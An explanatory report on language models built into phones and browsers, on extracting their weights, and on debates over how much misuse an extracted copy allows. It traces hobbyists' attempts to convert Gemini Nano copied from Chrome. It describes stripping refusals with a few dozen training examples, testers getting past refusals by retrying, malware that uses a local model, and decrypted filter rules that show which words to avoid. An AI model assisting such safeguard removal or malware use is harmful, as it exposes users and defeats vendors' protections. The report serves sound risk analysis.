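# Language models extracted from phones and browsers: reuse, removal of refusals, and how much misuse they allow

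## Built-in language models and what an extracted copy contains

A built-in model is a language model that a vendor installs with an operating system or browser and that runs on the user's device. Google ships Gemini Nano with Chrome and Android, Apple ships a model with iPhones, iPads and Macs, and Microsoft ships Phi Silica with Windows. These models can summarise text, rewrite messages and help detect scams without sending the user's words to a data centre. To make this possible, the vendor has to put a complete working model on a machine it does not own.

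Extraction means copying a model out of the product it shipped in. People have extracted Gemini Nano and uploaded copies for others to download. Anyone with a copy can modify it in ways the vendor never intended, including making it stop declining harmful requests, which is called refusal removal. How dangerous this is remains disputed and depends partly on what the copy contains, which is much less than the full product.

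### Weights, quantisation and adapters

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction by running the text through billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model consists of the weights, a description of how they fit together, and a table for cutting text into tokens. Anyone who has these and suitable software can run the model. The software is not hard to get, because Google has given outside developers direct access to the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome, and that engine also runs models that anyone may download.

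The size of a model file is the number of weights times the bits per weight. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, 3 billion weights take up 6 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and slightly less exact. At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, which the software then rescales, and the same 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 gigabytes.

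Apple (2025) went roughly that far with its on-device model. Rounding a finished model so coarsely would seriously damage it, so Apple rounded the weights during training, which let them adjust, and then trained a small set of extra weights to recover lost quality. By its own measurements, the compressed model did about 4.6% worse on MGSM, a set of maths word problems in several languages, and 1.5% better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) objects to accounts of a "uniform 2-bit scheme", and Apple's figures do show one exception, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which has 4 bits per weight. Someone who extracts a model gets the rounded version, without the more exact numbers that the vendor keeps.

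Those extra weights are an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large grids, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r, the rank, is small. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W measures 2,000 by 2,000, it holds 4 million weights, while B and A at rank 32 hold 128,000 in total, about 3% of that number. Because adapters are so small, training them takes few computing resources and downloading them is quick.

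Vendors use adapters to turn one general model into several specialists. Chrome's proofreading function, for instance, downloads its own LoRA weights to use with the base model, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). An adapter works only with the exact weights it was trained on, so every new version of Chrome's base model needs a new set. Apple offers developers a toolkit for training rank-32 adapters and warns them that they must retrain with each release. Someone who extracts a copy of a model doesn't have to keep retraining its adapters, because the copy's weights stay the same.

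### The main built-in models in late 2026

Vendors let third-party software use the built-in model through a sanctioned interface, a programming interface or feature that accepts a prompt and returns text without giving access to the weights. These models are all small by industry standards. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the size limit for flagship phones in 2026 at roughly 4 billion parameters with 4-bit weights, though Apple has found a way to exceed it.

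**Gemini Nano in Chrome.** Chrome tests the speed of the computer's graphics processor to choose between a larger and a smaller variant of the model (Google gives 4 billion and 2 billion parameters as examples). Some machines without a fast enough graphics processor can run the model on the main processor, and the rest get no model. Google's developer requirements (Google, 2024, since updated) are a desktop or laptop with either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and four processor cores. Both options also require 22 gigabytes of free disk space, though the installed model takes up only about 4 gigabytes, as Google confirmed to Kerns (2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*). Websites and browser extensions can use the model to summarise, write, rewrite, proofread or answer free-form prompts.

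According to Google, the download normally starts when a site or extension first calls one of these functions, but if scam detection is active, it sometimes starts soon after a new user profile starts up. Many users did not know it had happened. In spring 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome was installing the model without asking. For Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter checked his own machines. He found more than 4 gigabytes of weights on one Mac, deleted them, and saw them return within minutes; a second Mac and a colleague's laptop had none. Kerns had reported Google's reply that May: Chrome had offered the model since 2024, the model uninstalls itself when a device runs low on resources, and since February Google had been rolling out a setting to remove it permanently. Hanff's figure of 500 million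 devices for a mid-sized rollout is a guess.

**Gemini Nano on Android.** According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, a system service called AICore holds the model and keeps it up to date. Apps send requests to this service. Each app has a quota over short periods and over longer ones such as a day, and only the app in the foreground may use the model (Google, *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*). In April 2026, Google (2026) counted more than 140 million devices with Gemini Nano.

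Different phones carry different versions. The newest, Gemini Nano 4, comes in a fast form and a full form. *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (9to5Google, 2026) traces them to Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 4 E4B, two models with 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters that Google publishes for anyone to download. According to *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026), Google's documentation in August named the first seven phones for Nano 4, four in the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. But in November, *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* (石井, 2026) reported that the Pixel 11 had only just received the model, as a preview for developers. Most Android owners who have a built-in model therefore still have an earlier one.

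**Apple's on-device models.** Until 2026, every device that supported Apple's AI features had the same model of about 3 billion parameters. Apps reach it through the Foundation Models framework. Apple says the model is good at summarising, short dialogue and extracting facts from text, but is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

In June 2026 Apple announced two successors. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights in every computation. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. At 4 bits each, 20 billion weights would fill 10 gigabytes, too much to hold in a phone's working memory alongside everything else, so Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage. When a prompt arrives, a small dense part of the network selects the groups of weights that suit it, and the device loads them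 into memory next to a core that is always active. The selection changes only occasionally while the model writes its answer. All 20 billion weights are therefore on the device to be extracted, but a copy would be of little use without software that reproduces the selection step.

Only the better-equipped devices get the larger model. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee listed the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, and the newest Vision Pro headset, with release due in the autumn. Apple's graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model to the old one on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. Such figures come from Apple's own evaluations of models still in beta, as The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* points out.

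**Phi Silica** is the model Microsoft built for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a separate chip for AI work. It can take in only about 3,500 tokens at once, a few pages of text. Microsoft's current documentation doesn't give the number of parameters, and the company has published no evaluation scores, so comparisons with the other models are largely guesswork. Developers need an authorisation token from Microsoft to call the model. More recently, Microsoft has extended Phi Silica to ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics processor, so far only from Nvidia. Those PCs download the model on demand, and their owners can remove it. The weights are the same on both kinds of PC.

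### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Vendors restrain these models in two quite different places, and extraction separates them.

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights. After the main phase of training, developers train the model further on examples of good behaviour and on human judgements of its answers, which teaches it to decline certain requests. This training makes small changes across the model's billions of weights rather than adding a separate module that could be left out, so a copied model keeps refusing until someone modifies it. A copy also lacks whatever the original never learned. Apple says that it filtered profanity and unsafe material out of the training text for its 2025 model. To the extent that the filtering worked, the model will still lack that material even if a later owner removes the refusals.

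The remaining safeguards are separate software and rules. Apple distinguishes the alignment training of its models from its "guardrail models", which are additional models. Microsoft says that a filter scores both the prompts given to Phi Silica and its output for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. App developers set how strict the filter is in each category. In one document, Microsoft says that the system withholds the most severe content whatever the developer chooses. In another, it calls moderation "strongly recommended", which seems to imply that developers could leave it out, and acknowledges that filters reduce but do not eliminate the risk of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Fraud and malicious code are not among the four categories, so even an intact filter may catch little of either.

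An extracted copy of the weights includes none of this. Android's quotas, Microsoft's authorisation tokens and the codes of conduct that developers accept don't come with it either, although a licence may still bind the person who copied the file. The copy also stops receiving updates. Chrome looks for a new model each time it starts and replaces the old one entirely, so any improvement Google makes to the refusals reaches only connected browsers.

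However, extraction removes little oversight, because vendors have little oversight of on-device models to begin with. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can log requests and ban abusive customers, but Microsoft receives no prompts or answers from Phi Silica, since keeping them on the device is a large part of the product's appeal.

### Why the weights are hard to keep from the user

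The device's processor has to read the weights to produce any token, so they must be on the device in a usable form at least while the model runs. If the model is to work offline, the device must also hold everything needed to put the weights into that form, including the key if the vendor encrypts the file. Film studios and game publishers have the same difficulty with discs and downloads, because they must let customers use the content while trying to stop those same customers from extracting it.

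The strength of protection still varies. A desktop browser stores its data where the computer's owner can see it, and the Engadget reporter needed no special skill to find the weights once he knew they existed. Phones are more closed, because the operating system keeps apps away from each other's files and from those of system services. A vendor could go further by decrypting weights only inside protected hardware. Such measures make extraction harder, but they would have to hold on millions of devices, because a single extracted copy can be duplicated without limit. Microsoft presents it as a security benefit that Phi Silica runs inside the trusted environment of Windows rather than at an internet address. This protects against outsiders on the network, but much less against the PC's owner.

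### Extraction, use in place and published weights

A program can use a built-in model in place, which means calling it on the device where it was installed, without copying its weights out. Through the sanctioned interface, the program gets the vendor's version of the model with its refusals intact, and is subject to any filters and quotas. It can load an adapter where the vendor permits one, as Microsoft does for Phi Silica through an experimental interface, but it cannot change the base weights. Someone who extracts the model loses the convenience of having it already installed and running, but can move the weights to any machine, run them without the filters and retrain them.

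Sometimes the vendor itself releases a model very similar to the built-in one. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, and an open sibling is an open-weight model from the same family as a built-in model, or close to it in design and ability. Gemma 4 is the clearest example. Google calls it the foundation of Gemini Nano 4 and tells developers that code written for Gemma 4 will work on Gemini Nano 4, which has further performance optimisations. Anyone who wants to modify a model of this kind can download Gemma 4 instead of extracting one from a phone. This matters for marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow.

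Some built-in models have closer open-weight relatives than others. Phi Silica belongs to Microsoft's Phi family, which includes the openly published Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, but it is hard to judge how similar the two are without a size or a score for Phi Silica. Apple has released no model as close to its built-in models as Gemma 4 is to Gemini Nano 4. The nearest substitutes come from other companies. Apple's graders found its 2025 model competitive in English with two slightly larger open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B.

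## Three views on how dangerous extracted models are

Most of the arguments about extracted models, including the three views here, come from an older debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights at all. On the marginal-risk view, an extracted copy adds almost no risk, because the model is weak and anyone can download a comparable one. On the lasting-loss view, a copy outside the vendor's control is a permanent loss, because whoever has it can remove the refusals and nobody can monitor or recall it. On the use-in-place view, an attacker doesn't need to extract a model, because they can use the one already on the victim's machine.

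Supporters of these views disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Those who focus on marginal risk compare a world with the extracted copy to one without it, where every other tool is still available. Those who worry about lasting loss compare the copy with the same model under its vendor's control. Those who stress use in place are thinking of an attacker who never makes a copy.

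### An extracted copy adds almost nothing

This argument's two premises are that built-in models are too weak to help much with serious harm, and that someone who wants such a model can legally get an equally good one. Either would be enough on its own. If both hold, making every built-in model impossible to extract would leave attackers no worse off.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) judges the danger of open models by how much misuse they allow beyond what is already possible with closed models and older tools such as web search. An open model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but this adds little danger if the same facts are already on the internet. The paper cites two studies from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared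 with the internet alone. The comparison also includes existing defences, such as email filters, which can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. This reasoning was developed for open-weight models, so applying it to extracted ones is an extension.

Kapoor and colleagues examined one kind of cyberattack in detail, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, and judged the added risk from open models to be low. Attackers have had free tools for this for years. Defenders can run the same models and have better access to the systems they protect.

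The US government reached a cautious version of the same position. President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA's report, concludes that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. The NTIA counts a risk from a large open model as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An extracted model with 3 or 4 billion parameters would therefore be part of the NTIA's baseline.

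NTIA's support for the marginal-risk view is weaker than this makes it sound, though. The agency did not test small models and find them harmless. It left them out because Biden's order defined the subject that way, and it lists the omission as a limitation. It also warns that better designs can allow models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to match older, larger ones. The threshold doesn't even exclude every built-in model any more, since Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters. (NTIA's definition also requires strong performance at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify the model to reach it, and nobody has shown this for Apple's model.)

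The free alternatives have improved much since 2024, which strengthens the marginal-risk view. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight models with closed ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on a whole network, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was less able but very cheap. One long attempt at a network attack cost an estimated $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, compared with about $85 for the closed models. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

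Someone who can rent that much ability for about a dollar has little reason to want a model built for summarising text messages. Privacy complicates this, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people would have to use a hosting company, which would know which model they were running. An attacker who wants to work unobserved on a laptop needs a small model, but there are small open-weight models too, including Gemma 4, the open-weight counterpart of Gemini Nano 4.

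Small models can still be harmful. The clearest case of added harm that Kapoor and colleagues found was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, and many of the image generators involved can run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Once someone has adapted such a generator to depict a particular person, people with no expertise can use it. Built-in language models produce text, so the example does not apply to them directly, but it shows that a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. For text, NTIA thought that phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term risk that open weights add in cybersecurity. Deception requires fluent writing more than deep expertise, and vendors design built-in models to write fluently.

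Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined did not fully assess marginal risk. This left added danger unproven in most areas in 2024, but did not rule it out.

### A copy outside the vendor's control is a lasting loss

People on the marginal-risk side accept the basic facts behind this view. Kapoor and colleagues write that open models are distinctive partly because they can't be withdrawn and are hard to monitor, and NTIA agrees that users with the weights can remove safety features. The two sides disagree about how much these facts matter when similar models are already available.

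On the lasting-loss view, extracted models matter because the release of their weights cannot be undone. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, block users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a company can publish a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. Several of the paper's authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the argument is not confined to developers of closed models. The paper adds that tampering has to succeed only once, because whoever removes a model's safeguards can share the altered model with any number of others.

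All of this is about models that developers published deliberately, and most of it is about very large ones. The three parts of the argument do not apply equally well to a built-in model that someone has extracted.

**Removing refusals.** Of the findings on open-weight models, those on removing refusals apply most directly to extracted models, because the method requires only the weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. Some developers have tried training models to resist such tampering, but AISI says that a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods in minutes. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism of how models respond to terrorist misuse. The test found almost no guardrails left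 on open-weight models whose refusals someone had removed.

**Monitoring.** This part applies poorly to extracted models, because vendors see little of what people do with built-in models even before extraction. Tse and colleagues also mention that some services mark AI-generated content to make it traceable. Anyone running the weights with their own software can leave out these marks.

The argument about recall is stronger for built-in models than for open-weight ones. A company that publishes weights gives up control of them immediately, while the vendor of a built-in model keeps some. Google, for instance, could update Gemini Nano to refuse a newly discovered misuse, but the update would not reach extracted copies.

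However, those who hold this view apply it only to some models. AISI describes a persistent risk "for models with dangerous capabilities". Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier, meaning the most capable ones in existence, to avoid burdening the rest. Permanently losing control of a model is serious only if the model can do serious harm, and neither AISI nor Tse and colleagues claim that a phone-sized model can.

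There are three arguments that the loss matters anyway. One is that many people could use the copy. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill. A phone-sized model needs far less of both, so it may do less harm per user but has many more potential users.

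Another reply is that if people compare each new model only with those already available, each increase in risk can look negligible while the total risk keeps growing. NTIA uses marginal risk throughout its report but accepts part of this point, saying that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

The third view is that a copy can help people attack the original. NTIA notes that experiments on open weights can uncover ways to exploit closed models with similar properties. An extracted copy is even more useful for this because it is the same model that runs on millions of devices. Someone who has the copy can test jailbreaks on it without a quota and with full access to its internals, then use the successful ones elsewhere.

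If the lasting-loss view is right, it may be too late to address misuse once a model has been extracted. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, says that preventing users from seeing the weights on their devices is "not feasible". A vendor that accepts this should treat shipping a built-in model much like publishing it, and do the safety work beforehand. For open-weight models, AISI favours filtering harmful material out of the training text. In its research with the University of Oxford and the non-profit EleutherAI, this was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. AISI also recommends that testers retrain a model for harm before release, to see how bad the worst version would be.

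### The model is already on the victim's machine

Intruders who break into a computer often use legitimate programs already installed on it, because security software looks for tools brought in from outside. This is called living off the land. In 2023 the security company CrowdStrike found signs of it in about six out of ten detections.

*Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, applies the idea to language models. Malware can carry plain descriptions of the functions it needs and have a model write the code once it reaches the victim's machine, so the file contains little for a scanner to recognise. Other researchers had already done this with ChatGPT, but that requires a connection to OpenAI, which defenders can block. A model already on the victim's machine needs no connection, and the attacker doesn't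 have to send several gigabytes of weights with the malware.

The security company Dreadnode makes a similar point about malware. Malware usually contacts a server for instructions, and defenders watch for that traffic. Clark, in *Import AI 432*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes Dreadnode's observation that Copilot+ PCs come with a model, so malware on them could use it to choose actions locally. Such an attacker gains nothing by copying the weights out, because the vendor has already installed the model on the victim's computer.

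Both groups built working prototypes, but they used open-weight models (Phi-3-mini at Dreadnode, a Gemma 3 model at Oak Ridge) rather than models that vendors install, so applying their results to Phi Silica or Gemini Nano is again an extrapolation.

The argument holds only if the victim already has a model. Dreadnode acknowledged that its technique was limited to powerful workstations and Copilot+ PCs, and Clark added that most computers had neither a model nor a chip able to run one. The objection about missing models is now somewhat weaker, because Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers by default, as Android Authority reported with a statement from Google. The Engadget reporter's check of three computers showed that coverage is still uneven.

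The attacker also needs to have access to the machine already. A built-in model doesn't help anyone get in, although it might help an intruder stay hidden or adapt to what is there. The use-in-place view therefore covers a narrow group of harms. It has little bearing on a fraudster who writes scam messages on his own laptop and can choose between an extracted model and a published one.

Oesch and colleagues stress that malware must also use whatever model it finds on a machine, and that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. In their ranking of machines by exposure, a computer without a local model is immune to this kind of attack. A computer whose model has strong refusals is harder to exploit than one whose model has weak refusals, and a model without refusals will follow the malware's instructions. They conclude that organisations should treat refusal training as a security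 feature, though they expect the protection to weaken as people catalogue more jailbreaks.

Extraction still matters under that ranking, but for a different reason. Hobbyists sometimes install models without refusals for harmless purposes such as writing fiction, and Oesch and colleagues warn that these models are attractive targets for malware. An extracted copy with its refusals removed would add another such model to someone's PC. Attackers also face much less uncertainty with built-in models, since every Copilot+ PC with the same version of Phi Silica has the same weights. An attacker could prepare using an extracted copy, but could also buy one of the PCs and practise on that.

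### The questions that divide the views

The lasting-loss view depends more than the other two on how easily and completely refusals can be removed. If removal were difficult or badly damaged the model, a copy would keep much of its original protection. AISI's findings suggest that removal is easy, but they come from open-weight models in general, and a built-in model with 2- or 4-bit weights might respond differently. Supporters of the marginal-risk view can accept that removal is easy and complete, because whatever works on an extracted model should also work on the related open-weight model.

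The danger depends partly on how capable the unlocked model is. If an unlocked model with 3 billion parameters is no more useful than a search engine, it matters little that copies of it can't be recalled. Its usefulness probably varies by harm, since a small model can easily write persuasive messages but is much less able to give technical help with weapons. Malware that uses the model on the device without extracting it has the same limits, and the model's refusals are still intact.

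An extracted copy of Gemini Nano 4 seems to add very little to what open-weight models already offer, because it closely resembles Gemma 4. Apple's models are a better test of the marginal-risk view because they have no similarly close open-weight counterpart. If one of them clearly outperformed every open-weight model that runs on the same hardware, extracting it would give people something they could not otherwise get, and that view would fail for that model.

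An attacker needs to extract a model only to change its base weights, not to send it a prompt. The use-in-place view is therefore strongest for harms that a model will assist with while its refusals are intact, either because the request looks innocent or because a jailbreak works. It is weakest where the attacker needs a retrained model, because malware that relies on the victim's copy may find only one that hasn't been retrained.

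## What people did with extracted copies, and what stood in their way

The best-documented case is the extraction of Gemini Nano from Chrome in 2024. Hobbyists put copies online within weeks of the model's arrival in a test version of the browser, and could run them almost at once with free software from Google. They then spent months trying to convert the copies into a form that other software could run and modify, but by their own account they failed.

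### From Chrome to Hugging Face

Google announced in May 2024 that Gemini Nano would come to Chrome, and a few weeks later people noticed it in Canary, Chrome's test version. Users had to switch the feature on and wait for the model to download. Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) reports that the model gave quick answers of about a paragraph without an internet connection. It gave no answer to prompts that called for an essay, possibly because of a fault in the web page used for the chat. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, put the download at about 1.7 gigabytes and said he eventually found the file on his disk.

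By then copies were already in circulation. *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (Browsertech Digest, 25 June 2024) reports finding "an unofficial dump of the weights". It doesn't establish whether Chrome was using the version of Gemini Nano with 1.8 billion parameters or the one with 3.25 billion. The extracted copies show that it was the larger one, since the converted versions contain 3.24 billion. The article also predicted that Google would probably publish the weights itself if it opened the model to websites in the ordinary version of Chrome. Google did open it to websites, but published the weights of Gemma instead of Gemini Nano's.

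The copies appeared on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share models. On the page for one of them, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, the uploader explained how to run the model and, under "License", claimed to own none of it and to have "just extracted the model weights". Another user, oongaboongahacker, shared a 1.78-gigabyte file that had collected 19 likes by March 2025. The model has 3.24 billion weights, so the file uses about 4.4 bits for each, which means Google had quantised the model heavily before anyone copied it.

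Running a copy took little work, because Google's free inference library (the software that loads a model's weights and computes its answers) could open the file unmodified. One hobbyist used Google's software to run Gemini Nano inside Brave, a rival browser. The library could also run much bigger models. In August 2024, Google engineer Mullen (2024) described in *Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* how his team had changed the way the library loads weights so that models with more than 7 billion parameters would fit in a browser.

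Users learned what kind of model they had by trying it. *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, an upload that was online by July 2024, first described the file as a base model, one that has learned only to continue text, and warned that it "won't be very coherent". A later update said that the model seemed to have had some instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to answer requests. The uploader was also puzzled by an adapter that came with the model, and at first suggested that people apply it but later dropped the suggestion. Chrome uses adapters to specialise the base model for single features, so this one was probably made for one of those features.

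### Converting the files

A model that runs only in Google's library is of limited use to someone who wants to change it. Vendors save models for devices in formats designed for running them, and these formats usually leave out what training software needs to calculate how each weight should change. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) had to convert their copy of a much smaller model, an image classifier that Android uses to detect nudity, before they could work on it. The people with copies of Gemini Nano also wanted to convert them, so that they could use the model in the programs they already had.

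Much of the record of their attempts is in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Oh man*, opened by BoscoTheDog, who asked whether Gemini Nano could now run without Google's library. The repository's owner replied that this was the goal, but that for now it only passed requests to the copy inside the browser. The owner said they would adapt the result for use on web pages if someone could get the weights running as a Gemma model.

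Another participant, ethanc8, had written a conversion script but hadn't been able to test it properly. The script took more than two hours to expand the compressed weights, then ran out of memory while saving them, so ethanc8 moved the job to a hosted machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. BoscoTheDog also tried the script, but it failed because the file BoscoTheDog had opened was only 824 bytes long and didn't contain the model, although the error looked like a lack of memory.

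A complete conversion followed. According to *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, named after a common format for sharing weights, it took about 7 hours and 20 minutes and used about 83% of the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. The file that QuietImpostor shared was 13 gigabytes, more than seven times the size of the original, because it stored every weight at 32 bits. It came without software to run it.

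Another user repackaged this conversion as *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, in a format meant to help people adapt it to other programs. QuietImpostor redid the conversion as *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, calling the original code "heavily bugged and extremely slow" and crediting two commercial AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with fixing it. The new file stored each weight at 16 bits and was 6.49 gigabytes, half the size of the earlier one. It also arranged more weights in two-dimensional grids, which QuietImpostor hoped would make it easier to run the model as though it were Gemma 2.

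Johntaber, in *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, thought the new version "might be the best small model" and asked mradermacher, who compresses models for other people to use, to compress it. mradermacher was willing, and was surprised to learn that Chrome came with a language model. But the settings file didn't name the model's architecture, so the compression software couldn't identify the type of model. mradermacher was told that this was to be expected, because the code to run the model didn't exist yet.

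### Why the conversions failed

The contributors argued about lost precision, but this was probably not what stopped them. Expanding a 4-bit weight to 32 bits doesn't recover the digits that Google rounded away, just as writing 3.1 as 3.1000 doesn't make it a better approximation of pi. One participant in the *Oh man* discussion called the converted model "fake FP32" for this reason (FP32 is the usual 32-bit format). Another objected that it was a normal conversion to a wider format. Both were right, since the file was in the 32-bit format but was no more exact than before.

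Chrome itself runs the model with these rounded weights, so a correctly converted copy should behave much like the one in the browser. Guyomard and colleagues found no significant difference between a quantised image classifier and the version they rebuilt from it, though a classifier is a simpler test than a language model. The rounding does more harm when someone compresses the model again with a different method, because the second rounding adds its own errors. For this reason, the participant who complained of "fake FP32" saw no point in making new compressed versions. The problem would be greater with Apple's 2-bit weights.

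The undocumented architecture was a bigger obstacle. To run a model, software has to apply the grids of weights in the right order, divide some of them correctly between parts of the network that work in parallel, and rescale the results at the right points. Google's library could do this for Gemini Nano, but general-purpose programs couldn't, and the contributors had neither the source code nor a full description to work from. In another discussion, *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, one user asked what was stopping them from writing the code themselves, now that they had the weights in a standard format. Someone replied that it would be "very very very hard".

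One possible way round this was to treat Gemini Nano as a Gemma model. Gemma's architecture was public and many programs supported it, so if Nano worked in the same way, someone could rename and rearrange Nano's weights to run in those programs. The contributors couldn't be sure that it did, and they differed over which generation of Gemma to copy. One had used the first, and another asked why not the second. If Nano's architecture differs from Gemma's in even one step, a program may load the weights without an error and then produce nonsense.

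In January 2025, QuietImpostor uploaded a reshaped version of Gemini Nano called *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied*. It contains one file of 15.1 gigabytes and another of 6.49 gigabytes in a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. The smaller file is the right size for 3.24 billion weights at 16 bits each. If the larger file uses 32 bits per weight, like the first conversion, it has room for about half a billion more weights than Gemini Nano has, perhaps only because it stores one large table twice.

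Converting an extracted copy into the right kind of file did not produce a working model. In the *Oh man* discussion, the contributor working on the conversions reported that the second version was broken and that the files in the popular format didn't work either. This person wrote that adding Gemini's own architecture to existing programs would be easier but was beyond their abilities. The other participant agreed that there was "no point trying to force it".

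The hobbyists' results from 2024 are a poor guide to what is possible now. Google has since opened up Chrome's engine, and Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, whose architecture is public, so someone who extracted it would have to guess much less. A professional team might also have solved the problem that a handful of volunteers, working in their spare time, failed to solve in 2024.

### How far the copies spread

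Hugging Face shows downloads for the previous month, not the total since a model was uploaded. The available figures for Gemini Nano are all small.

| Version | File size | Downloads in the previous month | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 1.78 GB | Not tracked | None |
| First conversion | 13 GB | 7 | 2025 |
| Repackaged first conversion | Not given | 5 | January 2025 |
| Second conversion | 6.49 GB | 80 | March 2025 |

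These numbers are weak evidence of how many people have a usable copy. The only version that anyone reported running was the original file, and Hugging Face did not count its downloads. The 80 downloads in one month were of a conversion that its contributors called broken.

At least one copy stayed up for about two years. A second upload with the same title and description as the 2024 one was still on Hugging Face in July 2026. People have also kept uploading new copies. In January 2026, SanFengLee's *Upload 6 files* added files without a description to a repository called "gemini-nano-from-chrome", which was still online that June and had two likes. QuietImpostor's reshaped version was online in March 2025, but it is unclear whether it still is.

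### Other built-in models

Nobody seems to have published an extracted copy of Apple's model, Phi Silica or the Gemini Nano on Android phones. The evidence is thin, consisting of three general web searches for Apple's weights and one for each of the other two models, all in 2026. These searches would miss a copy on a private forum or file-sharing network, or one with an uninformative name. However, people have obtained other parts of these systems.

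**Apple.** Developers had less reason to extract Apple's model, because Apple gave them a version of it. Apple's toolkit for training adapters, described in *Foundation Models adapter training*, includes the base model's files, which developers can run on a Mac or on a Linux machine with a graphics processor. They must belong to Apple's developer programme and accept the toolkit's terms to download it. They also need Apple's permission to use an adapter in a published app, but not to train or test one.

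Apple is ending this arrangement. It has removed the two earliest versions of the toolkit, and the last one does not work with the 2026 operating systems. When a developer asked on Apple's forum about an update, the reply in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that Apple is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". People who want to modify the new AFM 3 models therefore have no official copy to start from, which gives them a new reason to attempt extraction.

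The material published from Apple's devices consists of instructions and filter rules used with the model. In August 2024 Willison discussed the instructions that Apple's software adds to users' requests, including one telling the model not to hallucinate (make things up). He expected that people would easily get the model to ignore them, especially those meant to keep generated images inoffensive. In 2025 BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of Apple's filter rules in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*. trebligdivad, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, noticed that one file combined a long list of terms about death with rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly. Anyone who can read such rules can see which words to avoid, without changing the model's weights.

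In May 2026 the French firm RESONEO published a similar find from Android's AICore service in *Tomorrow's AI phone, seen from inside a Google APK*. RESONEO decrypted 274 files that describe which features use which models, and recovered 14 sets of built-in instructions. One set tells the model to refuse to write a title for a text that tries to override the model's rules, and to stop if the text is harmful. The phone's software supplies these instructions with each request, so a copy of the weights would not include them. RESONEO describes the names, settings and instructions it found, and doesn't claim to have copied the weights.

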